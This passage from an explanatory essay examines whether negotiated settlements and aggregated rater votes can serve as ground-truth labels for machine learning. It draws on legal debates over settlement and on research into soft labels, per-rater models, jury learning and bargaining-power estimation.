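The training also gave a score of zero whenever the two sides failed to agree. Neither persona had an outside option, as the plaintiff in the lawsuit example did in going to trial, so even a bad agreement usually scored higher than holding out for a fair one.

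## Whether an agreed label can be the right one

Scoring every failed negotiation at zero, as in the training of the two personas, assumes that almost any agreement is better than none. Lawyers have argued about that assumption for decades, and machine learning researchers now argue similarly about votes and averages. Some see an agreed answer as a good estimate of the true one. Others think a fair procedure makes its result right, that several answers can be right at once, or that an agreement mostly records who was stronger.

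### Agreement as an estimate of the truth

Machine learning practitioners have long treated each rater's answer as a noisy estimate of one true label, as Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. On this view, disagreement is error, and combining many answers removes most of it.

Basile and colleagues object that the combined answer may represent hardly anyone. They cite a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and no expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. But someone who believes each image has a true diagnosis would expect this, because each expert makes some mistakes that the others don't.

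A compromise can also limit the size of the error when nobody can establish the facts. *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (Menkel-Meadow, 1995), a defence of settlement by a law professor and mediator, describes the legal scholar John Coons's argument that courts should then be free to divide the money. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a defendant owes $100,000 and a 40% chance that the defendant owes nothing. A verdict for the plaintiff is off by $100,000 in 40% of such cases. An award of $60,000 is never exactly right, but it is off by only $40,000 or $60,000.

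The award has a lower average squared error than the verdict (2.4 billion compared with 4 billion) but a higher average absolute error ($48,000 compared with $40,000). Coons's argument therefore works best if one large mistake is worse than several small ones.

It also needs errors that fall on both sides of the truth, and weak bargainers' settlements mostly fall below it. Votes can have the same problem. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if the average rating counts as the truth, anyone far from it is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. A rater from the group that a comment insults may understand it better than the other raters, and the average may then reflect the others' prejudice.

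### Agreement made right by a fair procedure

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described cases with no true answer to estimate. If people willingly place fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever they end up with is fair, because there is no separate standard for who should have the money. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. He contrasted it with a criminal trial, which can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

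Some labels can be right because people agreed on them fairly, just as the result of a bet is fair if the bet was. Until the team in Buenos Aires agreed whether an SUV was a car, there was no correct answer. The cost of repairing a floor doesn't depend on what people agree, so two people can negotiate fairly and still get it wrong, in the same way that a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict.

Rawls added that people must actually carry out a fair procedure for its outcome to be fair. It isn't enough that a fair bet could have produced the same outcome. This makes it hard to argue that a model's predictions are fair because the settlements it was trained on were. If a landlord and a tenant negotiate fairly, $300 may be the right payment between them, but a model that predicts a payment for another pair is only guessing what they would have agreed to if they had negotiated.

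Menkel-Meadow defends settlement partly for procedural reasons, such as consent, participation and dignity. She also argues that it can produce better results than a court. Two people who want the same slice of cake needn't cut it in half if one prefers the icing. Similarly, people in a dispute can trade things they value differently, including apologies and promises about future conduct, whereas courts mostly award money.

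A dataset that stores only dollar amounts leaves out these trades. If the landlord accepted $300 because the tenant also repainted a wall, the label makes it look as though the landlord gave up $200 for nothing.

In her subtitle, she limits her defense of settlement to "some cases". For settlements that affect many people, she wants courts to examine the result as well as the negotiation. To do that, courts need some standard for a good result other than the parties' agreement.

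### The case against settlement

The best-known attack on settlement is *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984). Fiss, a Yale law professor, was responding to a movement to resolve more disputes outside court. He thought its supporters pictured a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours of about equal strength, who settle by predicting what a judge would decide. He was thinking instead of cases such as an injured worker suing a large corporation.

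He first argues that unequal resources can affect a settlement in three ways. The poorer side may be unable to gather the information it needs to predict the verdict. It may need the money immediately. Or it may be unable to pay for the case, including the expenses a richer opponent can force on it through pretrial demands for evidence.

Each of these changes a number in the settlement equation. In the earlier example, a plaintiff with a bargaining weight of 0.2 settles the $60,000 claim for $46,000. The settlement falls to $38,000 if the plaintiff wrongly believes the chance of winning is 50% instead of 60%, or if the defendant can add $10,000 to the plaintiff's trial costs without raising its own. An urgent need for money lowers the plaintiff's bargaining weight. This part of the argument applies fully to training labels, because the dataset stores the result without the reason for it.

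Fiss then questions whether the parties really consented. A lawyer or an insurer may accept a deal that the client would have refused. A chief executive may settle to keep embarrassing facts from the shareholders. A large group, such as everyone who bought a certain food processor over ten years, often has a representative its members never chose. A settlement label can therefore record the wishes of someone other than the claimant. In Mexico City's labour court, for example, the forecasts led to more settlements only when workers came to the hearing themselves.

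Finally, he argues that "when the parties settle, society gets less than what appears". Judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the law, and they can't do it if the parties settle first. Settling a school segregation case, for example, might bring peace without racial equality.

A settlement also leaves later judges little record of the reasons behind it. A court-approved agreement governed the American meatpacking industry from 1920. When a judge had to decide in 1960 whether to change it, he first had to reconstruct the danger it was meant to prevent. Anyone updating an old dataset of settlements has a similar problem. The amounts don't show which facts or rules produced them, so it is hard to tell which labels should change when the law changes.

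Fiss accepts that money affects trials too. A judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to take part, but Fiss expects these steps to help only a little. He cares more that a court at least tries to ignore the parties' wealth, while in bargaining wealth counts as a legitimate influence.

Miceli and colleagues make a related argument about data work, in which the paying client's authority takes the place of the richer party's money.

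### Replies from the defenders of settlement

Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer answered in a 1985 article, *For Reconciliation*, that settlement is a way for people to repair a relationship, and they objected to the idea that justice is mainly something people get from the government. Their argument is a good one for neighbours who have to go on living next to each other. But it gives little support to using a settlement as a training label, since a model can reproduce the amount the neighbours agreed on but not the conversation that reconciled them.

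Menkel-Meadow challenges the claim that courts handle inequality better. Few cases reach a judge, and in those that do, private money often determines how well each side can present its evidence. She adds that some mediators deliberately try to correct imbalances of power. Her point about courts also applies to training labels. A developer can't remove the influence of unequal power from the labels just by replacing settlements with judgments, partly because some judgments are entered by default.

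She also thinks the critics contradict themselves when they complain both that settlements reflect raw strength and that they merely split the difference, since a party strong enough to win would have no reason to give up half. Under the bargaining model, both complaints could be true, because an even split can still favour the stronger side, as when the $60,000 claim settles for $55,000.

Her reply about public rulings is that the law can be unjust too, and that settlements sometimes improve it. Joint custody after divorce began as a compromise between parents before states wrote it into law. This is a good reason to let people settle, but it also shows a risk of training on settlements. A model fitted to earlier divorces would have predicted sole custody, and parents who relied on it might never have tried anything else.

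### People who were not party to the settlement

If a dispute belongs to the people in it, they can settle it on any terms they like, but training on the settlement applies those terms to other people. The tenant who gave up $450 to catch a flight never agreed to set the price of scratched floors for later tenants. Consent can justify the tenant's payment without justifying its use as a label for what the damage was worth.

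Fiss makes a similar distinction in law. A judgment can bind people who took no part in the case because its authority comes from the law, while a settlement gets its authority from consent, which outsiders never gave.

Lawyers have long used other people's settlements as a guide. Menkel-Meadow notes that publishers sell reports of settlements and that lawyers consult these reports when deciding what to demand. When she arbitrated claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, she found that fairness to people with similar cases increasingly constrained her decisions. Such consistency is valuable, and a model trained on settlements could provide more of it. But a lawyer who reads about an old settlement can argue that the claimant accepted it out of desperation, while someone who receives an offer based on a model usually can't see which settlements influenced the offer.

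An asbestos case from the 1990s shows how badly the interests of present and future claimants can clash. Twenty producers negotiated a settlement that also covered people who had not yet made a claim. Menkel-Meadow reports critics' complaint that future claimants with thickened lung linings but no current impairment did worse than the lawyers' existing clients with the same thickening, who had a separate settlement. She answered that without a deal, dying people might have waited years for any money. In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that the case could not go ahead on behalf of such a varied group, partly because its members' interests conflicted.

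The future asbestos claimants at least had someone negotiating in their name, but nobody negotiates for the people whose claims a model will later value. This does less harm when the model produces a forecast that both sides are free to ignore than when it produces an offer that one side can't afford to refuse.

### Keeping several answers

Perspectivists object to forcing people's different answers into one label. Basile and colleagues describe a weak and a strong version of this view. Under weak perspectivism, developers gather many opinions but may combine them, for example in a meeting where everyone can speak. Under strong perspectivism, they keep the answers separate through training or testing. The aim is to learn from disagreement and to stop a model from presenting the majority's opinion as objective advice. Keeping answers separate also protects people who would be too intimidated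 to speak in a group.

Some apparent mistakes turn out to be reasonable answers. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan workers whose image labels counted as errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. They also cite an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the rule than to say that it matched the description. A model trained on the factual answers would therefore find more violations than people would.

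The practical objections are serious. Basile and colleagues concede that their approach needs more raters, that standard training methods expect one label, and that testing is harder without a single correct answer. Fleisig and colleagues add that it is hard to remove careless answers without also removing minority opinions. Asking minorities for more ratings also takes up their time and may reduce their privacy, perhaps without giving them a better product. Most perspectivist research still tests its models against majority labels because there is no accepted alternative.

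Someone also has to decide which disagreements are worth keeping. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which a rater could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limits of reasonable disagreement are much harder to set for hate speech, and nobody can easily contest them if developers don't state them. Developers must also choose whose answers count. Medical questions may call for doctors, while a community's rules concern all its members. Developers still face these choices if they give each user a personalised model, because that model could support misinformation the user already believes.

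Perspectivism works less well for bargains than for ratings. A dataset could keep the landlord's demand for $500 and the tenant's offer of $100, but these may be tactics rather than opinions about the damage. The landlord might privately estimate the damage at $400. To record the two perspectives, someone would have to ask each party what they believed when they had nothing to gain or lose by their answer.

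### Whether every label is a construction

Högberg and colleagues would reject a sharp division between measured labels and agreed ones. They argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing what to observe, which instruments to use, which categories to allow and who assigns them. They therefore call reliability "situated", meaning that a dataset is reliable only in a particular context. They want developers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results.

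One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the 1990s its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were limited. Developers have since trained thousands of models that can read only tiny images.

That choice had lasting effects, but it didn't turn a 3 into an 8. Calling every label a construction obscures the difference between a biopsy result and a negotiated settlement. People make choices in both, but a second pathologist can examine the same tissue and find a mistake, whereas inspecting the floor wouldn't explain why one tenant paid $300 and another gave up $450.

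Högberg and colleagues don't answer this objection, though they answer several others, including that experts are neutral instruments and that more data would solve the problem. Their idea of situated reliability could accommodate it. A dataset's creators could document that its settlements are reliable for predicting payments between similar parties, but not for estimating damage. They would also need to describe who the parties were and how badly each needed a deal, which a list of technical choices could easily leave out.

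### What each view would have a model predict

Weak bargainers settle the earlier $60,000 claim for $46,000, and strong ones settle it for $64,000. A second example is an email that 60% of people would call rude.

Someone who believes in a true answer would want the model to predict $60,000 for the claim. Settlements would be useful evidence only once corrected for bargaining power. For the email, the model should predict "rude" if most raters are competent to judge.

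A defender of fair procedures would say the model should predict what fair bargaining would produce. That is $55,000 if fairness means equal bargaining weights, and $60,000, the claim's merit, if it also means equal trial costs. Either figure would be only a proposal, because the parties themselves would have to agree to it. The defender would want the email's label to come from a vote or discussion that the people affected would accept as fair.

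A perspectivist would have the model predict the 60–40 split over the email and, if possible, who would be on each side. For the claim, the equivalent would be to predict a range of honest valuations. The split between $46,000 and $64,000 isn't such a range, because it reflects how well people bargained rather than what they thought the claim was worth.

Fiss's argument rules out using the average settlement of $51,400 as the claim's value, but it also counts against a model that predicts verdicts. He complains that judges who approve a group's settlement compare it with a judgment they have imagined without a full trial, and a predicted verdict has the same weakness. Cohen (2009), in *Revisiting Against Settlement*, reads Fiss's essay as a defence of public morality against the logic of the market, a reading that makes the choice between courts and their alternatives less clear-cut. On either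 reading, a model could still show a plaintiff that similar people have received $51,400 on average, as long as nobody presents that as what the claim is worth.

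## Training and testing on something other than the compromise

A developer who doesn't want a model to reproduce a compromise has to give it something else to predict. For the email that 60% of people would call rude, the target could be the 60–40 split or each person's own answer. For the $60,000 claim, the target could be what the claim was worth, or what the two sides would have agreed on with equal bargaining power. All of these targets require information that most datasets of finished labels leave out.

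### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset on sarcasm. Steve says "hi!" and someone answers "hi". Four people rated the sarcasm of the reply from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label is 50% for a rating of 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3. A model trained on it learns to predict those shares instead of the average, 1.75.

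Such a model needs a different kind of test. Log loss is awkward because even a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split scores 0.67 instead of zero. Leonardelli and colleagues use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. Predicting 70–30 for a 60–40 split scores 0.2, and an exact prediction scores 0. For rating scales they use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far off the misplaced ratings are. Predicting a 4 in place of the single 3 for Steve's greeting would give a distance of 0.25, and predicting a 6 would give 0.75.

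With only a few raters per item, a soft label is a rough estimate. If 60% of people would call an email rude, only 35% of randomly chosen groups of five would split three to two in favor of "rude". A model that correctly predicted 60% for every such email would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the five-rater labels, because of who rated each email.

### One output per rater

A soft label doesn't show whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by training a model to predict each rater's answer separately. A shared language model converts the text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each rater uses those numbers to predict that person's answer. Raters don't have to label every item, because training skips missing labels. A developer who needs a single answer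 can take a majority vote of the predictions.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. They measured success by F1, which falls if a model misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones, and is 100 for a perfect result. At predicting the majority label, a model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. The model with one output per rater scored 59.5 and took only about two minutes longer to train. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and scored 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts.

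Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent because different people rate different posts. Two posts with the same insult can get opposite labels if they go to different groups of three raters, even if every rater is consistent. This would explain why a model predicts the majority better when it doesn't train on majority labels.

The separate outputs also help identify doubtful cases. Davani and colleagues measured how much the predicted answers varied, from 0 when all the outputs agreed to 0.25 for an even split. The average was 0.05 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.17 when it didn't, so a platform could send the posts with the most divided predictions to a human moderator. But a simpler model, trained only to predict the amount of disagreement, did about as well at finding contested posts, so a developer who doesn't need to know which raters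 disagree may not need an output for each one.

The method works less well when raters have labelled too few examples. In GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 raters had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and six had fewer than 100. Raters marked "fear" on only 1.6% of comments on average, so someone with 100 labels might have used it once or twice. The model with separate outputs did better than the majority model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 raters, it did better on four, although the two models' results still overlapped. Removing those raters also discarded their views.

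*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree and trains on the groups. It reports better results than training on majority labels or training one model per rater. In the earlier example about teasing emails, Dev and Eli would form their own group rather than count as two people with high error rates.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that predicts each rater's answer, and lets whoever runs it choose whose answers should count. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by describing who should sit in them, for example by gender, race and politics. The system picks matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, so that one unusual jury has little influence.

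To predict individual ratings, Gordon and colleagues combined a language model with a recommender system, the kind of software that predicts which films people will like. They trained this jury model on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, which run from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every rater. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

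The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. These gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data, and non-binary people 31.5 times. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The comments affected tended to be contentious, and two of the original raters would disagree about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments.

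The juries may not account for all of the 13.6%. Gordon and colleagues compared the juries' decisions with those of the standard model, which differs in design as well as in whose views it reflects. The jury model also predicted the average rating from a comment's original raters more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for the standard model. A cleaner test would run the jury model twice, once with seats that match the original raters and once with the moderators' choices.

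The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose it predicts that each of a jury's seven men would rate a comment 0.5 and each of its five women would rate it 1.6. The average is 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 for a toxic comment. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.05, which changes the label to toxic. This amounts to running the power test on a single label, with predicted jurors instead of real ones.

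Jury learning doesn't ensure that jurors are chosen fairly. A platform could leave out a group that its decisions affect, or use the jury to avoid blame for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries so that outsiders can object to it.

### What the shared tasks found

In a shared task, research teams train models on the same data and submit predictions for a test set whose labels they can't see. The Learning with Disagreements series has included three of these. More than 100 teams downloaded the data for the first, in 2021, but few took part. The second concentrated on subjective questions, such as whether a post was misogynistic, and 30 groups submitted predictions. The organisers' report, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), left open how to score models when people often disagree and whether modelling individual raters or groups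 of them helps.

In the third, held in 2025, 15 teams worked on four datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions of the soft labels separately from predictions of each rater's answer. The three best teams all predicted individual answers first, then combined them into soft labels. The overall winner showed a large language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as possible, then had it label a new item as that person would.

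Predicting individuals' answers was still hard. In one dataset, 506 people labelled online replies in nine languages as ironic or not. The winner got 28.9% of the individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. For the soft labels, the best prediction of the share of raters who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a fixed guess. With about five raters per reply, some of that error was probably unavoidable.

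Results were much better on the 500 language inference items that four people had labelled and explained. The best team's error rate was 12%, against 35% for predicting the most common answer. But the leading teams used the raters' written explanations as inputs. An explanation can reveal its author's answer, and a developer won't have one for a new sentence.

Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest couldn't test whether a model can predict a new rater's labels. Leonardelli and colleagues still say that the usefulness of modelling individuals or groups needs more thought.

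### Why demographic groups are a poor substitute for views

Most of a platform's users aren't in any dataset, so one option is to predict their views from their age, gender or race. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such information improves a model that already has an output for each rater. They used ratings from 5,002 people in the same toxicity dataset as the jury experiment, and added a layer to the model for each demographic group. As a check, they built a version that assigned people to groups at random.

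The real groups did no better than the random ones. The model could already learn from each person's earlier answers, so this result doesn't mean demographics are unrelated to people's ratings. Gordon and colleagues also tested a version of the jury model that was given each rater's groups but not the rater's identity. Its error was 0.81, slightly below the standard model's 0.90 but well above the full model's 0.61.

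Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried again with a larger language model and five datasets, on questions such as how polite an email was. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people the model had seen in training, but adding an ID number instead improved them much more. For people it hadn't seen, the demographic details made almost no difference.

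The details had mainly helped with raters whose combination of attributes was unique. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as a name would. The model can then learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

Filling a jury seat reserved for a conservative woman with a real rater who has labelled many comments is therefore much more reliable than asking a model to imagine such a person. Asking raters directly about their opinions may help, since opinions predicted racism ratings better than race did in Sap and colleagues' experiment. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) tests predictions from survey answers about online content as well as from demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion about how useful demographics are differs from theirs.

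### Predicting merit from an independent outcome

If all the raters share a mistake, predicting their individual answers will reproduce it. To avoid that, a developer needs an outcome that the raters didn't decide.

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis, a common cause of pain, from X-rays. Their standard scale comes from decades-old studies of white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or something else outside the knee could be adding to their pain, or the grade could leave out damage inside the knee.

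In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, instead of the doctors' grade, using only the X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained after adjusting for either the doctors' grade or the network's prediction.

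| Adjustment | Remaining racial gap in pain (100-point scale) | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Doctors' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the standard grade missed. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, which it couldn't have done just by detecting race from the X-rays and using it as a shortcut.

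Changing the label alone wasn't enough. When Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained only about half as much of the gap as networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups.

The network accounted for 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so neither is a good guide to how much pain a particular patient feels. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the X-ray the network was using. They calculated that choosing candidates for knee replacement by the network's predictions would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, but they didn't test whether surgery would help those patients.

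### When no independent outcome exists

The same approach could work for the scratched floor. If the landlord later paid $500 to have it repaired, the invoice would be a better label for the damage than the $300 settlement. But a landlord who received only $300 might have bought a $300 repair, and the invoice would reflect the compromise. Landlords who never repaired the floor would have no invoice, which creates a selection effect.

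Lawsuits are harder. A trial of the $60,000 claim ends in either $100,000 or nothing, so a single verdict doesn't show the claim's merit. The average of many verdicts would, but only if the cases that went to trial were like the ones that settled.

Experts can sometimes supply part of the answer. *An Empirical Examination of the Litigation Process in Medical Malpractice* found that the quality of care was an extremely important influence on whether doctors were liable. A developer could therefore learn a lot about a malpractice claim from an independent review of the care, but not the dollar value of the patient's suffering, which nobody can measure. Likewise, no later event could show whether a sarcastic email was rude. In such cases, a developer can predict the spread of opinion or try to estimate what a fairer bargain would have produced.

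### Estimating bargaining power from data

Economists use a method called structural estimation to study bargains they can't fully observe. They write equations for how the two sides behave and find the parameter values that best reproduce the recorded outcomes. They can then change one value and calculate what would have happened. If the bargaining weight were one of these parameters, a developer could set it to 0.5 and train on the recalculated settlements.

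In *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information*, Sieg (2000) applied this method to malpractice disputes in Florida. In his model, one side makes a settlement demand, and the other either accepts it or lets a jury decide. The two sides have different information, so some demands are rejected. The model reproduced most of the main patterns in the data, and Sieg used it to simulate reforms such as a cap on jury awards.

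*Bargaining with Asymmetric Information* (Silveira, 2017) studies plea bargains in North Carolina. In the paper's model, the prosecutor makes a single offer to a defendant who has a better idea of how likely a conviction is. The working-paper version (da Silveira, 2014) explains that estimation is difficult because no case shows both the offer and the trial sentence. Court records show the offer only if the defendant accepted it, and the trial sentence only if a jury convicted.

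Silveira's solution relies on some judges being stricter than others. North Carolina moves its judges between districts every six months. When a stricter judge arrives, defendants can expect a longer sentence if they lose at trial, but the evidence against them shouldn't change. By comparing sentences under different judges, Silveira estimated how prosecutors' offers respond to the expected trial sentence. Silveira then used a model to infer the defendants' chances of conviction and each side's trial costs from those offers.

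The fitted model can be used to estimate what would happen under conditions that the records don't cover. According to Silveira's summary for Microeconomic Insights, *Bargaining with asymmetric information*, a ban on plea bargains would lead to acquittals for more than 20% of the defendants who now receive prison sentences. But the remaining defendants would face much longer sentences, and the average defendant would be considerably worse off. The working paper also simulates giving prosecutors the same information as defendants. More defendants would then be convicted, so removing an inequality can hurt the side that is weaker in other ways.

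Neither Sieg nor Silveira estimates a bargaining weight of the kind a developer would need. Both assume that one side makes a final offer, which fixes much of that side's bargaining power in advance, as in the earlier example of the inventor and the manufacturer. Nobody can check this assumption from the final outcomes, because a different procedure combined with different chances of winning could produce the same outcomes.

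Using judges also requires assuming that a judge's strictness matters only through the length of the sentence, which can't be fully tested. A strict judge might also affect how hard defence lawyers work or which evidence the jury hears, and the model would then count those effects as a response to the sentence alone.

Estimates from different models can also differ in direction. Silveira found that low chances of conviction were relatively rare among Black defendants, while Jordan's study of Chicago concluded that Black defendants faced weaker cases. Both could be right, since the courts and crimes differed and a biased jury might convict on weak evidence. But the records contain no independent measure of the evidence that could settle the question.

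One way to get the missing information is to ask people for it. *An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the “Shadow of the Trial”* surveyed 1,585 prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges about a hypothetical case. Respondents estimated the chance of conviction and the likely sentence, and gave the best plea they would offer or accept. Their answers pair each plea with the expected trial outcome, which court records can't do, but the respondents had nothing at stake.

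### Why equal power doesn't restore merit

In the lawsuit example, if independent experts value the weak bargainer's claim at $60,000, the $46,000 settlement implies a bargaining weight of 0.2. Resetting the weight to 0.5 adds 0.3 × $30,000 = $9,000, for a corrected label of $55,000. The strong bargainer's $64,000 falls by $9,000 to the same amount. If the experts' valuation is $3,000 too low, the corrected label will also be $3,000 too low.

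This method is useful if experts value a sample of claims and the developer applies the results to similar ones. If experts had to value every claim, the developer could train on their valuations instead. Suppose plaintiffs without lawyers have an average weight of 0.2 in the sample. The developer could add $9,000 to the settlements of all such plaintiffs with the same trial costs. But a plaintiff who bargained well without a lawyer and already received $55,000 would then have a label of $64,000.

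Even a perfect correction leaves the label $5,000 below the claim's merit, because the plaintiff's trial costs are still higher than the defendant's. If the two sides' costs were swapped, equal bargaining power would produce $65,000, which is $5,000 above the claim's merit.

Some kinds of power affect the trial itself. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, attributes malpractice defendants' stronger position partly to more experienced lawyers and easier access to expert witnesses. If these advantages cut a patient's chance of winning from 60% to 50%, the settlement would fall from $55,000 to $45,000 with equal bargaining weights. The claim would be counted as weaker in this calculation, although the injury and the doctor's conduct are the same.

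The equal-power settlement is what these two sides would have agreed to if neither had been better at holding out. That amount may differ from what the injury was worth, so a developer who wants to know the injury's worth shouldn't use it as a substitute.

### What to record with each label

Most of these methods fail on existing datasets because nobody kept the information they need. The information a developer needs to store depends on what the model should predict.

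| Target | What to store |
|---|---|
| Spread of judgments | Each rater's first answer, an ID that stays the same across items, the date and the instructions |
| Merit | An independent outcome, how and when someone obtained it, and which cases have none |
| Settlement under equal power | Every offer and its date, both sides' expected trial costs, any non-cash terms, and independent valuations of a sample of claims |

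The 2025 shared task has a workable format for ratings. Each item lists the individual answers and the raters' IDs along with the soft label, and a separate file describes the raters.

If raters discuss an item, the dataset should keep their answers from before and after and record who made the final decision. It should also record whether raters saw a model's suggestion before answering. Raters' written reasons are useful too. In their review, Munir and colleagues describe methods that use these reasons to distinguish real agreement from low effort. They also warn that datasets often reduce people's identities to a few coarse categories, which is another reason to record relevant opinions and experience where raters are willing to share them.

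For settlements, the most valuable missing records are probably the rejected offers. A developer also needs to know whether a dismissed case ended in a private payment, and whether either side had seen a software recommendation. Independent valuations should come from people who haven't seen the settlement, since they might otherwise anchor on it.

Keeping rater IDs and personal details can expose people who expected to be anonymous. A record that a claimant urgently needed money would help a developer correct a low settlement, but it would also help an insurer find people who will accept less. A court or regulator could hold the records and release only average bargaining weights, though insurers would still learn from the averages which groups settle for the least money.
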